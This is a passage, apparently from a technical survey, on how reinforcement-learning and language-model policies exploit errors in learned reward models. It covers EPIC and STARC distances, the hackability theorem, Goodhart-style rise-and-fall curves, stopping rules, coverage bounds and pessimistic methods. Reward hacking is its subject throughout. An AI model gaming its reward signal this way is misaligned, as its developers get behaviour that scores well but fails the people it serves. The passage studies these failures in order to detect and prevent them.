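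For a chatbot that answers once, shaping adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt. Comparing two answers to the same prompt gives no information about this constant, but training does not need it. Agents that take many steps are a harder case. *TACO* (2026) trains language models to use tools and rewards intermediate progress with a difference of potentials. It presents the theorem as an argument that this is sound, not as a full guarantee, partly because its training algorithm normalises rewards across groups of episodes.

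### EPIC: comparing rewards after removing the shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores rescaling and shaping. They named it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step replaces each reward function R by a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

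Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. If R includes shaping, its own term contributes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The first two terms in the average contribute −γΦ(s′) and +Φ(s), which cancel this, and the remaining constants sum to zero. So C(R) is the same with or without the shaping.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

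The regret bound, in normalised form, is

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · (EPIC distance)

where ‖R‖₂ is the L₂ norm of the true reward. The constant K measures coverage: at no time step may the best policy or the trained policy make any transition more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does. With uniform coverage of 100 states and 4 actions, K can be as large as 40,000, and the bound is then informative only for extremely small distances.

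Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a maze where an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned rewards and with one, "Mirage", that they designed to defeat the method. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it pays more than the goal does. They then trained agents on each reward:

| Reward used for training | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True reward per episode |
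|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The distance predicted success well for the learned rewards but failed badly for Mirage under two of the three coverage distributions. An expert almost never goes near the misleading spot, so Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's transitions. Yet an agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst in the table. The bound still holds in this case because K is enormous. When the coverage distribution was a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which did reach the spot,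 the distance rose to 0.40.

EPIC also pairs states at random, so its averages include transitions that can't happen in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward model may score these transitions arbitrarily because they are so unlike its training data, and proposes a variant, DARD, that accounts for the environment's transitions.

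### STARC: bounds from above and below

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on an exact description of the harmless differences. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive rescaling, by shaping, or by how they divide a reward among the possible next states while keeping its expected value. For example, if an action leads to one of two equally likely next states, giving a reward of 1 in both is equivalent to giving 0 in one and 2 in the other. EPIC does not remove this last kind of difference.

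A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Standardise each reward function so that equivalent ones differ only in scale. One way is to pick any fixed policy, compute its value function V, and replace the reward by E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s), which is how much better action a is than that policy's usual behaviour in s.
2. Divide each result by its norm, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

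After the second step the two functions can differ only in direction, so a STARC distance measures the angle between them, up to constant factors. The upper bound covers any two policies π₁ and π₂ such that the proxy rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁:

J(π₁, R) − J(π₂, R) ≤ U · (highest true return − lowest true return) · distance

Under the lower bound, the loss for some such pair is at least L times the same product. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the two reward functions.

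With only an upper bound, the distance could be large even when the proxy would do little harm. The lower bound rules this out. If the distance is large, some change of policy does at least as well under the proxy but loses a lot of true reward. Any two distances with both bounds also agree up to a constant factor, so no later distance of this type can be much better. EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its own bound is relative to ‖R‖₂, which can be large even if all policies earn nearly the same. If true returns range only from 0.50 to 0.51, a regret of 0.01 is the worst possible result, but it is small relative to a norm of 1.

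Training would not necessarily reach the policies in the lower bound. In the invented chatbot example, good answers are worth 0.9, ordinary ones 0.4 and empty ones 0. If the reward model instead gives empty answers −100, full optimisation still produces only good answers. But the reward model scores a policy that always gives ordinary answers above one that gives good answers 99 per cent of the time and empty ones 1 per cent of the time, although their true returns are 0.4 and 0.891. This error makes the STARC distance large, which is a reasonable warning if training may stop at any point, but too pessimistic if it always runs to the end.

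The upper bound can also be weak, because U can be very large. Suppose a chatbot can give a million different answers, half of them worth 1 and half worth 0. The proxy scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores 2. The angle between the two reward functions is only 0.23 degrees, but the fully optimised policy always gives that worthless answer, so its true reward is 0. The theorem still holds because U is at least 250 in this problem, but U grows with the number of answers, so a small angle is reassuring only in a small environment.

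Because the constants are unknown in practice, experiments are a better guide to how well these distances work. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC distance that used the same norms. The choice of norm mattered more than the choice of method. With one poor combination of norms, the correlation for EPIC's standardisation fell to 0.05.

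EPIC still has one advantage. It does not depend on the environment's transitions, so it can compare rewards before anyone knows where the agent will work. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards in a grid with a cliff have the same best policy when the ground is firm, but when it is slippery, the best policy for one of them takes a detour. However, no distance that ignores transitions can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference and regret is always zero.

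### Almost every proxy can be hacked

Since a STARC distance above zero guarantees that the proxy misranks some pair of policies, it is natural to ask which proxies misrank none. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, and unhackable if there are not. Ties don't count as a disagreement. They proved that over the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that all policies earn the same return. (The true reward could also be the trivial one.)

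This is because policies can randomise. Suppose the true reward and the proxy both give the best answer 1 and the worst answer 0, while a third answer has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.7. A policy that gives the best answer 65% of the time and the worst answer 35% of the time earns 0.65 on both. This is better than always giving the third answer under the true reward, but worse under the proxy. The same method works whenever the two functions place any policy at a different fraction of the way from the worst to the best, however small the difference.

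The theorem still holds if one considers only policies whose proxy return is close to the highest possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. Restricting the policies to a finite set helps, because every true reward then has at least one proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to it.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1, 1). The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable, but (1, 0, 0) is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. If the robot can randomise, (1, 1, 0) becomes hackable too. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90 per cent of the time gives a true return of 1.9 and a proxy return of 0.9. Switching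 to always cleaning only the attic lowers the true return to 1 but raises the proxy return to 1.

This is a much stricter standard than the three in the first section, and it ignores the size of the loss. A proxy that rounds the true reward to the nearest tenth is hackable, but the 2ε argument shows that it can only misrank policies whose true returns are within 0.1 of each other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is less strict, since it compares the optimised policy only with the base policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their own definition is arguably too strict. It also counts policies with a high true return and a low proxy return, which training is unlikely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change. The theorem therefore shows that nearly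 every proxy could mislead some training run, but not how often or how badly.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) address both questions geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so it can be plotted as a point. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. With one state and three actions, the polytope is a triangle, and with four actions it is a tetrahedron. Each face consists of policies that never take a particular action in a particular state.

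Return is the sum of occupancy times reward, so a reward function acts as a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Only the component parallel to the polytope affects how policies are ranked. The perpendicular component consists exactly of potential-based shaping, so projecting a reward onto the polytope removes all shaping. The angle θ between the projected true reward and the projected proxy is a STARC distance. It is 0 degrees if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 180 degrees if they rank them in the opposite order.

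Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises proxy return fastest. At first it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and if θ is below 90 degrees the true return rises too. Eventually the path meets a face, because the probability of some action has reached zero. The path must then turn and follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy return. This new direction can point away from the true reward, and then the true return starts to fall. Each further face forces another turn, after which the proxy return rises more slowly per unit of distance. The risk of a fall in true return therefore grows as training proceeds.

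A choice among four actions, A, B, C and D, illustrates these points. The true rewards are (10, 8, 0, 0) and the proxy rewards are (10, 8, 0, 11), so the proxy's only error is to overrate D by 11. Projection here means subtracting the average, which gives (5.5, 3.5, −4.5, −4.5) for the true rewards and (2.75, 0.75, −7.25, 3.75) for the proxy. The cosine of the angle between them is 33.5/√(83 × 74.75), or 0.425, so θ is about 65 degrees.

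Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent goes through these points:

| Point on the path | A | B | C | D | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| C reaches zero | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.38 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| B reaches zero | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 10.6 | 4.0 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11.0 | 0 |

At first the policy mostly gives up C, which is worthless by both measures, and the gain from this outweighs the loss from using D more often. Once C is gone, D can only gain probability that A and B lose, and the true return falls.

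Most training methods follow a smoother path. A softmax policy with temperature T gives each action a probability proportional to e^(proxy reward/T), which is also the exact result of KL-penalised training from a uniform base policy with β = T. Lowering the temperature increases the amount of optimisation:

| Temperature | Probability of C | Probability of D | Proxy return | True return | Relative slope to next row |
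|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.55 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.71 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 11.0 | 0 | |

The last column gives the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved, divided by the length of the projected proxy. This ratio would be 1 if the policy moved straight along the proxy's direction. The true return peaks at about 5.1 and then collapses. A softmax policy reaches a face only at temperature 0, but coming close to one is enough for the collapse.

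### How often the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments to find out how common such falls are: grids, grids with a cliff, trees and environments with random transitions. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing angles to the true reward. They optimised each proxy at 27 strengths, using either a bonus for randomness or a softmax over long-run values, and recorded the true return at each strength.

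The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 runs. This counts falls of any size, and small falls were much more common than large ones. When the proxy was at a wider angle, the fall was larger (a correlation of 0.29) and the peak came earlier. The number of states made no significant difference.

The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how the researchers chose the proxies, so it is not an estimate for real reward models. Mixing in a random reward spreads the error over all states, whereas a learned reward model may be accurate nearly everywhere and very wrong in a few places. Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in language models, so the pattern also occurs outside small invented problems.

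### Stopping at a safe angle

If a designer knows an upper limit on θ, the geometry provides a rule for when to stop. Suppose the next training step makes an angle φ with the projected proxy. A true reward at angle θ from the proxy can be as much as φ + θ away from the step, and if this exceeds 90 degrees, the step might lower the true return. That is the case exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, and cos φ is the relative slope in the table above. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

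(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the projected proxy)

The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures. Normalising the returns does not affect the rule, because it shrinks the gain and the distance by the same factor. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, and would keep training in just the cases where the theorem calls for a stop.)

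In the four-action example, sin 65° is 0.91. The first softmax step is safe because its relative slope is 0.99, but the second step's slope is 0.89, which is below 0.91, so the rule stops at a temperature of 10. The true return there is 5.0, just short of the peak. On the steepest-ascent path, the rule stops exactly at the peak of 5.7.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that if the slope keeps decreasing along the path, as it does for steepest ascent, this stopping point has the best worst case of any point on the path, taken over all true rewards of a fixed length within θ of the proxy. In their experiments the rule prevented a fall every time. But it also stopped many runs that would have gone on improving, and the average loss of true reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment:

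| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

True reward fell in fewer than a fifth of the runs, and most falls were small, so the rule often gives up more reward than it protects. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would decrease, even if nearly all the others would still increase. This makes sense only if a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement. The rule gave up less reward when θ was small, so it is most useful for proxies that are already good.

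### The angle is unknown

The main practical objection is that nobody knows θ, because it depends on the true reward. The designer has to assume an upper limit on θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if that limit is too low. In the four-action problem, assuming that θ is at most 20 degrees would give a threshold of 0.34, and training would continue to a temperature of 2, where the true return of 4.3 is below that of the starting policy. If the limit is too high, training stops too early and loses reward. For example, if D were worth 11, so that the proxy was perfect, stopping at a temperature of 10 would give 8.7 instead of 11.

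In large problems, the limit also has to be very precise. In the example with a million answers, setting the limit to the true angle of 0.23 degrees makes the rule stop steepest ascent in time, and the true return is almost 1. With a limit of 0.1 degrees, the rule never stops it, and the true return ends at 0.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward. Existing estimates are much too rough for a stopping rule, which needs the angle itself. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances by sampling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.38 for a random reward.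 They ranked the three rewards correctly, which is enough for choosing between reward models.

The angle also gives every state-action pair the same weight. For a language model, nearly all possible answers are nonsense that no sensible policy would produce, so these answers could largely determine θ. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by using correlation under the base policy, which weights each answer by how often the base policy produces it.

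A designer can also update θ during training, by pausing whenever the rule requires a stop and collecting more information about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure where each request for information yields a better proxy and a smaller limit on the angle. They prove that it reaches the best policy if the limits are always valid and shrink towards zero. But to get valid limits, the designer has to ask people about actions that the policy still rarely takes, since those may be the ones whose reward the proxy overestimates.

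## When the error is small only on average over the training data

A reward model's average error can be far larger on the trained policy's answers than on the data used to fit or test it. How much larger it can be depends on coverage, meaning how often the data contain the answers the policy gives.

### Two bounds on a policy's average error

Let d(y) be the share of answer y in the data, π(y) its probability under the trained policy, and e(y) the size of the reward model's error on it. The policy's average error is

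Σ π(y) · e(y) = Σ d(y) · w(y) · e(y), where w(y) = π(y)/d(y)

The visit ratio w(y) is the factor by which the policy makes the answer more common than it is in the data. Putting the largest ratio in place of every w(y) gives the first bound:

average error ≤ (largest visit ratio) × (mean error on the data)

Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2 gives the second:

average error ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the data)

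Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the data. In tasks with many steps, the same bounds hold with state-action pairs in place of answers and occupancy measures in place of probabilities.

Suppose one bad type of answer has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 10. The model scores all other answers correctly, and their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the data come from the base policy, the mean error is 0.001 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1. Full optimisation always picks the bad type, so the average error rises to 10. The visit ratio of the bad type is 10,000, and so is 1 + χ². The first bound is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 and the second is 100 × 0.1 = 10. Both equal the actual average error, so neither can be improved.

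Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, because an answer can win only if it is among the n draws. In this example it has the following effects:

| n | KL (nats) | Chance of the bad type | Average error | First bound | Second bound | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10% | 0.95 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
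| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | 6.3 | 10 | 7.1 | 0.37 |
| full optimisation | 9.2 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true return peaks at n = 100 and then collapses, although the reward model is exactly right on 99.99 per cent of the base policy's answers. The second bound is loose at n = 100 because the policy mostly shifts towards good answers with correct scores, and this shift also raises χ².

The same failure can occur without an extreme score. If the developer caps all scores at 1, the mean error falls to 0.0001, but the bad type still has the highest score and a fully optimised policy still earns nothing.

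The reward model's training data can come from a source other than the base policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures coverage relative to those data, and its bound likewise multiplies the error on them by a chi-squared coefficient. If annotators compared answers from an older model, the data may cover the policy poorly even before optimisation begins.

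### Coverage over many steps

Visit ratios can become enormous in long tasks if they compare whole histories. Jiang and Xie (2025) illustrate this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from data collected in advance, using an example with one state and two actions. The policy that collected the data chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. The new policy is twice as likely to take that action at each step, so its history over 50 steps is about 10^15 times as likely under the new policy as under the random one. But its occupancy measure puts only twice as much weight on the first action as the data do. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the ratio of occupancies is the relevant one, and the data cover the new policy very well.

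This shortcut is not available when the reward model scores a complete answer. If a policy makes each of an answer's 500 tokens 2 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as likely. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) therefore doubt that a good policy's largest visit ratio stays within any useful limit when answers are long.

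### Pessimism

As before, the regret is at most the reward model's average underrating of the best policy plus its average overrating of the trained policy. Writing ε for the root-mean-square error on the data and C(π) for 1 + χ², the second bound gives

regret ≤ ε·√C(best policy) + ε·√C(trained policy)

The best policy's coverage is fixed before training starts, but the trained policy's coverage depends on which policy training produces. A guarantee for ordinary training therefore needs data that cover every policy it might produce. Theorists call this very strong requirement all-policy coverage.

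Pessimism removes the second term. Instead of maximising the proxy return, the learner maximises the lowest true return that the error bound allows:

L(π) = J(π, R̂) − ε·√C(π)

The trained policy's true return is at least its L, which is at least the best policy's L. The best policy's L is at most 2ε·√C(best policy) below its true return, so the regret is at most that amount, and it is enough for the data to cover one good policy. In the example, always giving the bad answer has a proxy return of 10, but its L is 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0, which equals its true return.

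*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a bound of the same form, with C − 1 in place of C. The 1 drops out if the scores are first shifted so that positive and negative errors on the data cancel. The paper also points out that the learner has to know the size of the error and the coverage of every candidate policy. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, the learner also needs a limit on that misfit, and a worst-case limit may be too crude to be useful.

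### A single misleading comparison

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that the standard way of fitting a reward model can fail however much data there is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their counterexample has four actions and, in effect, two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1:

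| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with action 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with action 1, one with action 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one with action 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, action 2 beats action 3 about 27 per cent of the time. When this happens, the only evidence about the first feature suggests that its weight is positive, so the fitted reward model scores action 1 or 2 above action 4, and the policy's regret is at least 1. Collecting more comparisons of actions 1 and 2 doesn't help, because the first feature is in both and cancels out. The expected regret therefore stays above 0.1 for every n.

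The pessimistic version considers all weights that fit the data reasonably well and rates each policy by its value under the worst of them. The first weight remains very uncertain, which lowers the ratings of actions 1 and 2. The value of action 4 depends only on the second weight, which the learner can estimate accurately from the many comparisons of actions 1 and 2. The learner can therefore choose action 4 even though no annotator compared it with any other action.

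The coverage condition reflects this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖

where d is the number of features, φ* is the best policy's average feature vector and v is a reference vector that the designer can choose. The matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ, where x is the difference in features between two compared answers. The last factor is small if the comparisons varied the features that set the best policy apart from the reference. For action 4 it is close to 1, so the regret bound shrinks as 1/√n. For action 2 it is √n, so the uncertainty never shrinks. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

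Real reward models are neural networks, not weighted sums of fixed features. For non-linear rewards, the corresponding error bound contains a term that does not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties for moving away from the original policy can roughly substitute for their method, but the choice of penalty matters a great deal.

### What best-of-n needs

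Best-of-n needs good coverage even with the true reward, because it can only choose among answers that the base policy produces. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) measures coverage by the share of a good policy's answers whose visit ratio is at least M. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that share is no more than half, 2M·log(1/τ) draws are enough for best-of-n to fall short of the good policy's return by at most the share plus τ. For example, if the share is 5 per cent for M = 100 and τ is 0.05, about 600 draws keep the shortfall to at most 0.10.

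With an imperfect reward model, more draws also bring more exposure to its errors. Huang and colleagues proved that, once n is large enough, the regret against a good policy with coverage C is at most of the order of

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε·√n

for rewards between 0 and 1. The first term is the risk that no sufficiently good answer is among the draws. The second comes from the change-of-measure bound, since 1 + χ² is at most n. Take C = 10 and ε = 0.001, and leave out the constant factors. The sum is 0.70 at n = 100, falls to about 0.08 at n = 1,700 and is back up to 0.32 at n = 100,000.

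Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n has a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which it can do no better. They also proved that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼·ε·√C on every problem with coverage C. Halving the reward model's error would halve this limit but reduce the best-of-n bound by only about 37 per cent. If no answer's visit ratio under the good policy is much above the average, a well-chosen n also gives a regret proportional to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor.

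Sriraman and Block object that this analysis uses the wrong measures. Annotators only compare answers, so the numerical size of the true reward may have no meaning, and best-of-n ignores the size of scores. Sriraman and Block instead measure error by how often the reward model and the true reward rank two of the base policy's answers differently, and success by win rate. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, while Huang and colleagues' alternative can be arbitrarily worse than Sriraman and Block's own variant, which penalises large visit ratios directly.

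Setting n too high is still dangerous under either analysis. In the rare-answer example, the two rewards disagree on only 1 pair in 5,000, yet the fully optimised policy loses almost every comparison. A slightly dull answer and a dangerous one also count the same towards win rate if both lose, so expected reward is the better standard when some failures are much worse than others. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward.

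### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of optimisation. It aims to give each answer the probability

π(y) = b(y) · max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where b is the base policy, β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the exact solution when a chi-squared penalty takes the place of the KL penalty. The algorithm draws n answers to estimate λ, then goes through a further batch and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. With a suitable β, the regret is of the order of ε·√C, which matches the limit for all methods up to a constant. Further draws make the sampling more accurate without strengthening the optimisation, so the guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

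The weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. In the rare-answer example this makes a large difference:

| Method | Chance of the bad type | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| KL penalty, best possible β (about 1.9) | 1.4% | 0.54 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.015 | 6% | 0.89 |
| Best-of-100 | 1% | 0.98 |
| Full optimisation | 100% | 0 |

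No KL penalty gets the true return above 0.54. A penalty strong enough to counteract a score of 10 makes the policy treat scores of 0.5 and 0.9 almost alike. Best-of-100 does best because it uses only the order of the scores, but the developer would need the true rewards to know that 100 is the right number. The best parameter value for the chi-squared method also depends on unknowns, namely the error and coverage.

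In experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues compared their pessimistic method, using the best β, with best-of-8,192. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 per cent relative to the base policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With stronger reward models, the two methods were often statistically indistinguishable. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong. A policy can then raise the probability of all correct answers by the same factor, which is the case where best-of-n has its better guarantee.

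Any pessimistic method needs a way to recognise which answers the data cover, which is difficult in practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a predictor network to reproduce the output of another network and treats a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. It lowers the scores of such answers before best-of-n selection. The paper proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-n, but only for a linear reward and under assumptions that it describes as somewhat strong.

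### When more data can replace pessimism

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) argues for ordinary, non-pessimistic training. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, no answer's visit ratio can exceed e^(range of scores/β), so every policy that training can produce has some coverage. Under the paper's conditions, the total regret over all rounds therefore stays bounded if people keep comparing answers from the latest policy. This is plausible, because a bad answer that becomes common soon appears in the new comparisons. But for a score range of 10 and β = 1, the limit on the visit ratio is about 22,000, which is too high to prevent the failure in the rare-answer example before new data arrive.

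If the data are fixed, their amount limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model each answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they proved that

gain in true return ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. They conclude that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million justifies about 4.6 more nats and raises the maximum gain by only about 21 per cent. The model excludes any generalisation from one answer to another, which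 is what rescued action 4 in Zhu and colleagues' example. Even so, a square-root-logarithmic curve of this kind fitted their language-model experiments closely.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

All these bounds are upper limits, and a policy can do well even when they are uninformative. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) took standard datasets for simulated robots, replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards, and trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms that learn only from recorded data. On many datasets the agents performed well despite the wrong rewards. Some did better than the policy that had collected the data, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

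The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot has to move forward, and an episode ends when it falls, so long recordings tend to show good behaviour. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about anything beyond the data, so it prefers behaviour that the recordings show continuing for a long time. That keeps it upright whatever the reward labels are. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises the given reward among policies that stay within the data. If all such policies have nearly the same true return, even a completely wrong reward can do little harm.

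The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. In the HalfCheetah task, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that simply imitated the data. Datasets that mixed several kinds of behaviour also required a good reward, because an agent could stay within the data and still behave badly. Li and colleagues conclude that more diverse data can make an agent more sensitive to reward error. They also warn that if the bias conflicts with the designer's intentions, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

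### Rewards that fail a new policy

Narrow data have the opposite effect when the learner is not pessimistic. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied a common procedure in which a policy and a reward model train together. The policy produces behaviour, synthetic annotators compare samples of it, and these comparisons update the reward model, on which the policy then trains. Afterwards they froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

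In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied the total training of the first policy from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. More training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the compared behaviour was already good, so the reward model had little information about the clumsy behaviour of a policy early in training. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this made the new policies worse, but they did not test it separately. A reward model may have a small average error on its data and work well for the policy that produced them, yet work poorly for training a policy that starts elsewhere.

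In a second experiment, an agent in a grid of 20 by 20 cells earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first policy seldom visited the outer room, and some reward models scored cells there higher than any in the inner room. Many new policies headed for those cells and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures in this grid.

McKinney and colleagues note that their tasks were simple. In another small grid, training the first policy for longer did not harm the new ones. Their results still undermine the common practice of checking a reward model by whether the policy trained alongside it behaves well. That policy supplied much of the data, so it is among the policies the data cover best.

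## Noise, tails and what a KL limit can guarantee

Coverage bounds allow for the worst case, in which the reward model's errors fall on the answers that optimisation favours. A more hopeful assumption is that each answer's proxy score is its true reward plus independent random noise. Optimisation is much safer under this assumption, but how safe depends on how often the noise takes extreme values.

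### Independent Gaussian error

Suppose that the true reward and the error both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions over the base policy's answers. If selection by score raises the proxy return, the share of the gain that is real is

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-1,000 therefore gives the following gains, in standard deviations of the true reward:

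| Error variance relative to true variance | Share that is real | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| equal | 50% | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| nine times larger | 10% | 10.2 | 1.02 |

The true gain is 3.24 times the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. That correlation is 0.71 in the second row and 0.32 in the third. KL-penalised training behaves similarly. With K nats of KL divergence, the largest possible true gain is √(2K) times the correlation. Best-of-1,000 uses 5.9 nats, which makes √(2K) equal to 3.44.

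Noise makes optimisation less efficient in this model, but the true return never falls. Even with the noisiest proxy in the table, going from 1,000 draws to a million raises the true gain from 1.02 to 1.54. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured do fall, so the model must be wrong about real reward models in some way. The assumptions most likely to be wrong are that the error is normally distributed and that it is independent of the true reward.

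### Light and heavy tails

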